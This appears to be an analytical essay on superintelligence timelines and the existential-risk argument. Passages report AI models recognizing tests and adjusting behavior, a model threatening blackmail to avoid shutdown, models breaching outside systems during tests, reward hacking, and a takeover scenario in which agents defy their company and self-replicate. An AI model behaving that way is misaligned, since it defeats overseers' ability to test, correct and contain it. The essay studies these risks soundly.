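Patel's answer to Jim does not rebut Naam, whose figures come from inside OpenAI and Google, where employees have the best models and every reason to use them well. If AI in those companies reliably completes only fairly short pieces of real research, then either the automation of research is further away than Patel thinks or automating short pieces is enough to speed research up a great deal. METR's assessment supports the second explanation for Anthropic, at least up to a doubling of research speed. It is unknown how much more a company could speed up research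 this way.

Researchers who know this evidence still disagree. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the same chance above 50%. They agree that the difference is not huge and that even Erdil's figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

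## What could make superintelligence take longer than a decade?

Erdil's median date of 2040 is compatible with everything METR measured at Anthropic. AI can double the pace of research at one company in 2026 and still not surpass people at almost everything by the end of 2036. Today's methods may not be able to produce some essential ability, or AI may have to spread through the rest of the world before it can improve much further. Money, chips or electricity may run short, and developers or governments may decide to slow down.

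In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) defends a skepticism that accepts how fast AI has improved. He argues that forecasts of superintelligence within a few years need unusually strong evidence because they describe the largest and fastest change in human history. But he knows of no decisive argument against them, and he thinks the best arguments dispute the speed and scale of the change, not its direction. Whether superintelligence takes longer than a decade depends on speed, but a modest delay isn't enough, since a forecast moved from 2028 to 2034 still falls within ten years.

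### Missing abilities

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was chief AI scientist at Meta until late 2025, considers large language models a dead end. According to Brown University (2026), investors have staked hundreds of billions of dollars on the idea that these models will reach human-level intelligence, an idea LeCun called "complete BS". He wants to build world models instead, which predict how an action will change the world. A machine with a world model could compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one. It would learn from video, audio and scientific data as well as text.

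In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun also asked for lasting memory, reasoning, and safety designed in from the start. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* reports that at the 2026 RAISE Summit he called language models "completely useless" for video and industrial sensor data. He thinks this explains why nobody has built a household robot, or a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could.

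LeCun has a commercial interest in this view. He co-founded AMI Labs to build world models, and it has raised more than $1 billion. Smith (2025) reported that LeCun was seeking a valuation of about $3.5 billion before the company had launched. He has also forecast human-level AI sooner than his reputation suggests. In 2024 he wrote that it would take "several years if not a decade", though possibly much longer, as Sarma and colleagues note.

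AI's mathematical results in 2026 contradict one of his arguments, that language models cannot plan. In ten days of November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), AI systems helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, along with many other results. People still set the agenda and supplied the first strategies. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) discusses 372 papers of AI-generated mathematics that OpenAI released in October. One contains a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the papers, but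 he expects some once people understand the ideas.

Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, took the Riemann proof as a sign that superintelligence was arriving. LeCun replied that an AI that still can't drive is an odd sort of superintelligence, as Imperatrice (2026) reports in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. LeCun is right that superintelligence has to exceed people at far more than mathematics. But an AI doesn't need to drive to do AI research, and one that became good enough at research could then work on the software for cars and robots. His reply is therefore a good objection to Wang's claim about November 2026, but not to a forecast of superintelligence for 2030.

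Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the field, wrote in 2022 that deep learning, the method behind these systems, was "hitting a wall", but it kept improving. He has also argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, in which explicit symbols stand for objects and rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra built such models while playing the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which players work out the rules for themselves, and kept compact notes on what each control did. Astra scored 63%, or 99% with extra software around it, and beat human performance on 96% of the levels.

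In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) accepted reports that the system was a real advance and felt vindicated. He may well have been right that AI needs world models. But a company that started from language models now has at least simple world models, so the lack of them is no longer a strong reason to expect a long delay.

Marcus still doubts that such abilities will hold up on open-ended tasks. Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that OpenAI had not disclosed how its system found the October proofs or how often it failed. He thought the system might be a real step toward AGI, or might depend on Lean, a proof-checking program, and be useless outside mathematics. At the end of 2024 he bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage about ten tasks for AI. As far as Marcus knew in September 2026, no AI had managed any of them.

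METR's November tests support part of this doubt, since the models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Patel's complaint that AI can't learn on the job also still applies. A model can improve at hard problems while getting worse at ordinary work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, found GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than before but less useful in many ways, and he kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes.

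Some skeptical arguments became outdated within months. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (November 2025), El Louadi wrote that AI progress showed no sign of speeding up and that people had made every major advance in the design of AI models. As evidence of diminishing returns, he noted that annual gains on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, had fallen from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose almost fivefold. But GPT-4 had already scored 86.4% in 2023, so another 16-point gain would have exceeded the maximum score. METR dates the acceleration at Anthropic to October 2025, the month before El Louadi's paper. He is still right that no AI has kept improving itself without people.

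In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) has lost patience with skeptics who name a new test each time AI passes the old one. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that it would be time to panic once AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium Prize problems, both of which have now happened. His complaint is fair against anyone who denied that these things would happen. But AI still has gaps, and Patel was writing about one of them, learning on the job, well before the mathematical results.

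| Claim | What happened in 2026 | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis | Overtaken |
| Language models cannot plan (LeCun) | They produced long proofs and completed about half of the software tasks that take people 27 hours | Overtaken where a computer can check the answer |
| They lack world models (LeCun, Marcus) | GPT-6 Astra modeled unfamiliar games | Overtaken for simple digital worlds, open for video and sensor data |
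| Models originate no advances (El Louadi) | An AI proof used a new construction | Overtaken in mathematics, open for the design of AI |
| AI cannot learn on the job (Patel) | GPT-6 still could not work as Patel's video editor | Stands |
| AI is weak where answers are hard to check (Marcus) | METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful | Stands |

How long the remaining gaps will last depends partly on whether AI can help close them. Sarma and colleagues describe a strong skeptical view, in which current systems lack general intelligence and cannot invent the designs that would reach it. Making coding and testing easier would then help little until a person had the right idea. Patel replies that many important designs, including the transformer, combined existing ideas. Neither side can say when a breakthrough will come, so this argument is a better reason to widen the range of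 forecast dates than to choose any particular late one.

### From AI research to everything else

Superintelligence could also come long after AI automates AI research. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) has second thoughts about METR's findings on Anthropic, which he had at first largely endorsed. He points out that METR studied the automation of AI research, and that its evidence is not relevant to the next step, from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that outperforms experts in every field. The need for expert data from other fields could slow that step.

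Some people think going from automated AI research to superintelligence could take a decade or more, according to Sarma and colleagues. If AI took over AI research at the end of 2027 and the rest took ten years, superintelligence would arrive at the end of 2037. A person can therefore accept the AI Futures Project's date for automated research and still expect superintelligence to be more than a decade away. Critics reply that very capable systems would find ways around the obstacles. That seems more likely than not, since automated researchers would have ten years to learn to manage with less data, but nobody has tested it.

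Tadepalli also thinks METR's readers have given AI too much credit for the acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as a major cause, but it did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the growth rate of experimental compute makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast, even if AI helps no more than before.

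The twelvefold speedup that Anthropic's staff reported came from informal Slack polls, in which people answered with emoji. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade-off, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to use the best current AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of only 1.3 times, which would make overall progress about 10% to 12% faster.

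His estimate is probably too low for AI's total contribution, because the question leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already added, and he also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. But if extra chips explain much of the acceleration, it should fade once the supply of chips grows more slowly.

Google DeepMind's recovery also makes Tadepalli doubt that having the best internal AI determines which company leads. In the spring, its public models were far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but by November they were competitive. Tadepalli acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic may still have stronger unreleased models, so the recovery is only weak evidence.

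### Slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They expect AI progress to continue, but they reject the idea of a sudden takeoff and think superintelligence, as people usually describe it, is incoherent. They describe what they consider the median outcome but don't give probabilities.

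*AI as Normal Technology* separates three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as the language model. Innovation turns those methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. Diffusion spreads those products through the economy, as people first adopt them and then reorganize their work around them. In slides on the paper, Narayanan gives the example of people who start by making simple apps with AI and may end up with software tailored to each person. A developer can train a model in months, but a hospital that buys a product based on it still has to test the product, retrain staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

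Narayanan has pointed out that few people used reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, after OpenAI made them available. O'Reilly reports that on a given day, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and 7% of its paying users did. OpenAI could increase use by changing a default setting, so this is weaker evidence than the history of electricity. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI tests, offers stronger evidence. Thompson quotes him as saying that AI cannot yet do any job that existed in 2022 from start to finish without supervision, not even translation or customer support.

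The mathematical results do not refute any of this. The thesis that AI is a normal technology doesn't require models to be weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had accepted the thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it.

However, only a few companies need to adopt AI for AI research to be automated. Their employees know the technology, can write their own tools and do not have to wait for a hospital or a regulator to change its procedures. METR found acceleration at Anthropic, while most firms elsewhere reported no effect on productivity. Sarma and colleagues note that some people find this combination especially worrying, because outsiders would see little of what AI could do until a company chose to release it.

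Narayanan answered this point in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI performs. He argued that people were confusing delegation, automation and progress. A company can delegate tasks to AI without automating them, automate tasks without automating the whole process, and automate the process without making faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they ship products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much users have gained. He expects AI to take over whatever research work people can specify as a task, while people do the work that connects the tasks. He also worries that researchers who use the same models will end up with the same ideas.

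METR's assessment, which appeared several weeks later, is the best evidence against Narayanan's comparison with software teams, because it measured improvement in the models rather than the amount of code. But Tadepalli doubts the explanation for that improvement, so Narayanan could still be right, and Anthropic's chart still showed 0% of research at the highest level of automation.

Narayanan concedes that human control could break down if AI research became a closed loop with no people in it. He would rather regulate that loop than limit computing power, and he welcomed OpenAI's statement that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". He still doubts that such a loop would lead to superintelligence, because he thinks the main bottlenecks lie outside AI companies. For example, if an AI needs clinical trials to get better at medicine, it has to wait for patients and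 hospitals however good it is at AI research. Slow adoption therefore gives little reason to expect a delay in automated AI research, but it could add years to the step from there to superintelligence.

### Money, chips and electricity

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

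A simple calculation gives a sense of how much a shortage would matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that superintelligence requires 1,000 times today's effective compute. If computing power grows by a factor *c* each year and better algorithms multiply its value by a factor *a*, the wait in years is

log(1,000) / log(*c* × *a*).

| Yearly growth in computing power | Yearly gain from algorithms | Wait |
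|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3-fold | 3.4 years |
| 1.6-fold | 3-fold | 4.4 years |
| None | 3-fold | 6.3 years |
| None | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

Even if computing power stopped growing, superintelligence would be delayed by less than three years as long as algorithms kept improving at the same rate. But algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the last row, slower research pushes superintelligence well beyond a decade. The effect of a chip shortage therefore depends mostly on how far AI can make up for missing experiments, which is also the main uncertainty about the research feedback loop.

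A loss of confidence among investors could cause such a shortage. The Nasdaq Composite, which includes many technology companies, fell 5.5% on November 5, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). It later lost its whole gain for the year in the week of the Riemann proof, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

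Falling share prices make it more expensive to raise money for new data centers, but the existing ones keep running. El Louadi borrows the phrase "digital lettuce" for AI chips, because they lose their value so quickly. They lose much of it because better chips come out, so in a slump the old ones would stay competitive for longer. AI companies also have far more money than in earlier booms. Sarma and colleagues note that Cyc, the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, received about $500 million over a decade, and that large technology companies now spend more than a hundred times that amount on AI infrastructure every year. The table suggests that a sharp slowdown in investment lasting a few years would delay superintelligence by one to three years if research continued. A delay of a decade would require a much deeper and longer slump.

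Local opposition to data centers is also growing. On November 3, 2026, US voters sided against data centers in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A company that loses such a vote can build in another county, state or country, which might delay that project by months or a year.

Moving a data center project elsewhere is harder because few places can quickly supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* (2026) estimates that the computers at Colossus 2, the largest AI data center operating in September, can draw 946 megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Scattered local votes seem unlikely to delay the whole industry by more than a year or so, but a national ban or a general shortage of electricity could stop growth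 in computing power in the affected country, as in the lower half of the table.

### Deliberate slowdown

Developers have already stopped some work on purpose. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Even if both pauses had halted all progress at the company, they would have delayed it by less than four weeks. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short in alignment tests. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

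Amodei's September essay called for a more lasting slowdown by all the leading developers. His November follow-up listed five things AI legislation should include and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own, according to Mowshowitz.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The Next Web reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that both men said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

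OpenAI's Pachocki suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the actual words of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, its perplexity is

(1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

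Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also thought that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. This last objection seems right, because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at mathematics or programming without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could therefore keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

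OpenAI and Anthropic both supported limits in early December but had not settled what to measure, and customers had already sued several developers over their talk of slowing down. An agreement that covered every leading developer could delay superintelligence for as long as they all kept to it, but it could fail within months if one expected the others to cheat. Of all the possible delays, such an agreement is the hardest to forecast from trends, because it depends on decisions that nobody has made yet.

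### When a forecast changes the outcome

A forecast can miss its date because people respond to it by slowing AI development. Mowshowitz says his own timelines would lengthen if companies or governments limited the pace. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date also assumes no substantial slowdown, so missing that date after a slowdown would not show that the forecast was wrong.

Such a miss should lower a reader's confidence in a forecaster less if there was a slowdown. In an invented example, one forecaster gives superintelligence a 60% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with one. A skeptic gives it 5% and 2%, and a reader starts out thinking each is equally likely to be right. If the date passes with neither superintelligence nor a slowdown, the reader's confidence in the forecaster should fall from 50% to 30% (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95)), because the forecaster had given this result a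 40% chance and the skeptic 95%. If there was a slowdown, they had given it 90% and 98%, and confidence should fall only to 48%.

A forecaster could misuse this reasoning to excuse any failure. Forecasters can guard against this by saying in advance what counts as a substantial slowdown and how much time it would add. OpenAI's pauses of August and September could explain why a predicted event came a month late, but not why it came three years late. People can also check the forecaster's predictions for the period before the slowdown, as Lifland and Kokotajlo did when they compared *AI 2027* with the events of 2025.

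Forecasts can also make superintelligence arrive sooner. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies investing most in AI often make the boldest predictions, and that a company may spend heavily only because it fears a competitor will get there first. A prediction of superintelligence by 2030 could then attract the money that makes it possible by 2030, and the forecaster would seem to have understood the technology better than they did.

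## Why would superintelligence threaten human existence?

The early arrival of superintelligence is alarming only if it would be dangerous, which a forecast of its arrival date does not establish. MIRI's *The Problem* gives the best-known argument that it would be. The argument has four premises: AI will not level off near human ability, superintelligence will pursue goals, those goals will be the wrong ones, and a superintelligence with the wrong goals will be lethal. The conclusion that humanity should expect to go extinct depends on all four, so a critic needs to refute only one to defeat the argument.

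### No ceiling at human level

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the level of the best human scientists. In about a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, started with no knowledge of the game and surpassed every human player in three days. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire, and that a developer can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips. Human brains could not grow as freely, partly because babies' heads have to fit through the birth canal.

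Go is a favorable example because a program can play against itself millions of times and the winner is always clear. Few other activities are like that. The premise would fail if the abilities that matter most reached a limit soon after the human level, perhaps because the necessary facts are missing or events are too chaotic to predict. Such limits exist; for example, no amount of intelligence would let anyone forecast the weather on a particular day next year.

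AI could far exceed people even if each system were only as good as a top expert. If a company ran 100,000 copies of such a system, each working ten times as fast as a person, they would do a million years of expert work every year. The premise that superintelligence is possible is therefore the hardest of the four to reject. Most reasons to expect slow progress imply only that superintelligence will come late, not that it is impossible.

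### Would it have goals?

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes AI models, even superintelligent ones, as tools that act only when people tell them to and have only the purposes that developers build into them.

MIRI's premise is compatible with most of this. Here, a system has a goal if it steers events toward some result and adjusts when something gets in the way. A chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent does, and it needs no feelings or wishes to do so. The argument can therefore also hold despite an objection from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who Brookings reports holds that general intelligence requires sentience and that language models have none. She may be right about what counts as intelligence, but an unfeeling system that outplanned every government would still be dangerous.

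AI companies also have a strong incentive to build systems that pursue goals, because customers will pay more for an agent that finishes a long job than for one that needs help at every step. Public models already complete long software tasks that require them to notice when a plan has failed and try another.

A superintelligent system would be much less worrying if its goals always ended with its task. Today's models mostly seem to work this way. A model that has fixed a bug does not go looking for more after the conversation ends. It is unclear whether this will still be true of systems that companies train to run research programs for months. An instruction to finish one project within a budget and then stop is safer than one to keep making a company more successful, but businesses will want to give both.

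### Why the goals might be wrong

Developers often reward something slightly different from what they want. Brookings describes a case in which researchers trained a program to collect points in a racing game. They expected it to win races, but it drove in circles collecting points and never finished. A mistake like this does little harm in a game, and the researchers could see it on the screen.

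More careful instructions would not fully solve the problem, because developers do not write a model's goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that companies grow AI systems instead of crafting them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behavior scores well, and many different goals could produce the same scores. They compare this to evolution, which favored people who left more descendants. Humans came to enjoy sex and sweet food, then invented contraception and artificial sweeteners, which let them enjoy both without having children or consuming sugar.

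One such goal is to please the grader, the person or program that scores a model's answers during training. A model with that goal would look helpful unless the grader rewarded something the developers didn't want. Researchers could test for this goal by telling a model that its grader and its users want different things, then seeing whose wishes it follows. But the model might behave differently outside the test.

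Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, thought a superintelligence could easily surpass people in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning. He still considered it crucial to give the system friendly motivations from the start, because a system could understand what people value without acting on it.

Carlsmith (2025) offers the most useful challenge to this premise in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a direct reply to Yudkowsky and Soares. He accepts that AI may have alien motivations but argues that such an AI can still follow instructions safely in the situations that matter. Developers could then use these systems to make the next generation safer. Similarly, an employer can rely on an accountant with different values as long as the accountant won't steal when given the chance.

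That is much easier to achieve than perfect values, and if Carlsmith is right, wrong goals do not lead almost automatically to extinction. It is still hard, because the situations that matter include a system's first real chance to seize control, which developers can imitate but not fully rehearse. The system would also have to behave well every time. If it had 10,000 such chances and a one in 10,000 probability of taking each, the probability of at least one attempt would be about 63% (1 − 0.9999^10,000). The disagreement therefore depends on how reliably good behavior in training carries over to new situations, which nobody knows for systems much more capable than today's.

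### Why wrong goals might be lethal

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains the standard illustration. Someone tells a superintelligent AI to make paper clips, and it takes resources from everything else to make more. People would try to stop it, and it can't make paper clips if they switch it off, so it has a reason to protect itself and fight them even though it doesn't hate anyone.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that systems with very different final goals would all benefit from surviving, gaining resources and avoiding interference. Yoshua Bengio, whom Brookings quotes, thinks a subgoal of survival creates "the most dangerous scenario".

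Arepo (2026), who disclaims expertise in the field, thinks people have defined instrumental convergence so loosely that it may never have yielded a real prediction. *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* also argues that the idea, on its best interpretation, poorly describes how actual AI systems behave, and that it resembles other sweeping predictions people made before they had any evidence, few of which came true.

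Arepo is right that the argument cannot apply to every possible goal. A system that has to write a poem by noon gains nothing from ruling the world, and trying would make it miss the deadline. But some powerful systems with ambitious, open-ended goals would be enough to create the danger, and companies have reasons to build such systems. So instrumental convergence is believable as a tendency, but the claim that almost any goal leads to disaster needs much more support than it has.

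A system might also seek control and fail to get it. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that deciphers DNA and quickly invents life forms and self-replicating factories to serve its purposes. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* objects that living organisms may be too complex for anyone, however intelligent, ever to understand fully. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could design such things by thought alone. It would probably need many experiments, which take time and may attract attention.

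But a takeover might not require any new biology. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI systems can copy themselves and so might become more powerful than people and far more numerous. Human institutions also run on computers, and many people will work for whoever pays them.

### From a company's servers to the government

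*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) outlines a scenario Christiano described to Patel, which depends on computers and human confusion rather than exotic inventions. AI systems increasingly take over the research at a leading AI company, and their abilities grow very quickly. A large group of AI agents inside the company then stops obeying the company and gains effective control of it. The agents copy themselves to computers elsewhere. Before long, billions of superhuman copies control the infrastructure that depends on the internet, and they overthrow the US government. Christiano considers this plausible within 6 to 12 months, though he stresses that the timing is very uncertain.

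Christiano argued in his Toronto lectures that a government might fail to stop an AI system because the system could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting aims against one another (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government tried to shut the system down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI, the government or a technology company was to blame for the trouble. Christiano also thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months, which might leave little time to find out.

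Competition between countries makes stopping harder. Gibbs reports that Christiano especially fears that an adversary could already have the technology when the United States decides that further development is unsafe. American leaders would then have to continue work they considered dangerous or stop while a rival went on. Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages each side to neglect safety, and that a country could win the race and then lose control of its own system. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence, so the United States may be able to avoid provoking that race.

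The scenario has some weak points. Billions of copies would need an enormous number of chips, and most advanced chips are in data centers whose owners can cut the power. The copies would have to hide what they were doing, persuade the owners to leave them running, or make the owners afraid to shut them down. They would also have to work together without any of them warning the company. Copies of one model have the same training and may therefore have the same goals, which makes cooperation plausible, but nobody has seen it on anything like this scale.

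Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, observes that Christiano could have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. So Christiano did not invent the danger to fit this year's news, and most of his scenario comes from reasoning older than the systems it describes. The recent evidence mainly concerns how soon it might happen.

Christiano is not confident that anyone knows how to keep superintelligence under human control. In Patel's summary, he thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of working. Fixes for the ways models cheat on their training tasks, along with better graders, should help with the next few generations of models. After that, the hope is that AI systems will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion. People would then have to judge safety research done by systems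 whose own alignment was still in doubt.

This does not mean that failure is more likely than not, because developers can combine methods, though this helps less if the methods share weaknesses. If three methods each had a 40% chance of working and failed for unrelated reasons, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If the same problem would defeat all three, such as the system learning to hide its aims from every check, the chance would still be 40%.

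### What tests of present systems show

In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. Part of its reasoning was that the models were probably not hiding strong abilities, and that its tests were very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior everywhere. If the tests had missed it, however, Anthropic thought it only "somewhat likely" that other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. Its case therefore depends heavily on this kind of misalignment being absent.

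Outsiders have had limited ability to check this argument. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined it for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

A correct judgment that a model poses little risk offers much reassurance about superintelligence only if the model is safe because it has no harmful goals. A more capable version may then be safe too. If the model is safe only because it lacks the ability to cause harm, each improvement makes it less safe.

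Tests are also harder to interpret when a model can recognize them. According to Gibbs, Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can recognize tests and already adjust their behavior to what they infer the evaluator is looking for. Recognizing a test does not make a model dangerous, since a well-behaved model may do so just as easily.

Still, such awareness makes a good result less informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. Suppose also that safe models always pass a certain test and that misaligned ones pass 30% of the time. After a pass, the chance of misalignment falls to

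0.2 × 0.3 / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 1) = 7%.

If nine in ten misaligned models recognize the test and behave well until it is over, misaligned models pass 93% of the time, and the chance of misalignment after a pass is still 19%. This makes a very useful test nearly worthless, even though the model's answers look exactly the same.

Training can also make the evidence about risk less reliable. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the models safer or taught them to do well on the benchmarks. Cotra therefore wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can draw their own conclusions.

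### Incidents outside the test environment

Real incidents, such as the July breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI models, are valuable because nobody staged them to measure alignment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

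Hall recounts that in July, Anthropic blamed the three incidents it knew of more on faulty operations than on faulty alignment. In September, after finding the fourth, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. Both explanations can be correct, because someone made a mistake in setting up the tests, and a more careful model would have stopped when it saw signs that the systems were real.

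These incidents support a more modest part of the argument, that a system can pursue an assigned task in ways its developers would have forbidden. They also show that leading companies sometimes fail to contain their own models. They do not show that a model was seeking power, because cybersecurity tests reward models for breaking into computers, and in these cases the models carried on where they should have stopped. Christiano's scenario requires both forbidden behavior and failed containment, but on a vastly larger scale and with systems that keep resisting after people notice.

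### How far the evidence reaches

A misaligned system that understood its position would have little reason to rebel while it was weak, since people would retrain it. Most of today's models are helpful most of the time, but this is limited evidence that they are aligned, because a patient misaligned system would behave in roughly the same way as an aligned one.

Still, if break-ins and deception by AI models are evidence of danger, their absence must be at least weak evidence against it. Someone who grows more worried whatever the models do is ignoring that evidence. A model waiting for a chance to rebel would also need to make long-term plans and conceal them, so a weaker model is less likely than a stronger one to have an elaborate hidden plan.

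Bad behavior in current models doesn't reliably predict how later ones will behave either. Companies may learn to remove the recklessness of a 2026 model, as they have removed other faults, because customers don't want agents that break into strangers' computers. But the recklessness may instead survive in a form that is harder to see. Anthropic acknowledges that its own assessment is limited, partly because abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and because models may be aware of being tested more often than it believes.

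The largest difference is whether people can correct the system after it fails. OpenAI and Anthropic were able to investigate this summer's incidents, notify the victims and change their procedures. Engineers have made most technologies safe by learning from accidents in this way. A system that could prevent people from correcting it would end that process, so developers would have to get alignment right before the first failure of that kind. Present evidence can help developers improve the next model, but it cannot show that the improvements will be enough for a system whose failures are no longer visible and repairable.

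### Do machines have any drive to rule?

LeCun has long argued that fear of an AI takeover confuses intelligence with ambition. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that people want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives as their ancestors competed for food, mates and status. An AI system has no such history, so in their view it would not have these drives unless someone built them in.

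The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the robot's goals, and that it would be remarkably stupid to build a very powerful machine without them. The remaining disagreement is over whether developers can reliably build in those safeguards, which is the alignment problem.

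Language models also weaken the comparison with evolution. They learn from human writing, in which people seek power, fear death and lie to protect themselves, so they can reproduce such behavior without having evolved. Brookings mentions a test in which an Anthropic model sometimes threatened to expose an affair to avoid being shut down. The situation was artificial, and the model may only have continued a familiar kind of story. But a threat from a system with real access to someone's email would do the same damage whatever caused it.

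LeCun's objection refutes the popular idea that a machine would seek power because it is intelligent, but not the argument that it would seek power because power is useful for almost any large, open-ended project.

### Is this an ordinary security problem?

Some security specialists think the incidents of 2026 are a familiar kind of problem. Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the current incidents have generally been security incidents. If the immediate danger is that agents access systems they shouldn't, better security may be a more achievable first step than alignment. Dinaburg declined to predict the future and admitted that alignment looks much harder than his own work.

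His advice is sensible for the incidents that have happened, because a model that cannot reach the internet cannot use it to break into anyone's systems, whatever its goals. But existing defenses were built for human attackers, who cannot work without rest. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne warned Hall that 10,000 coordinated agents with enough motivation and intelligence will eventually find a way through.

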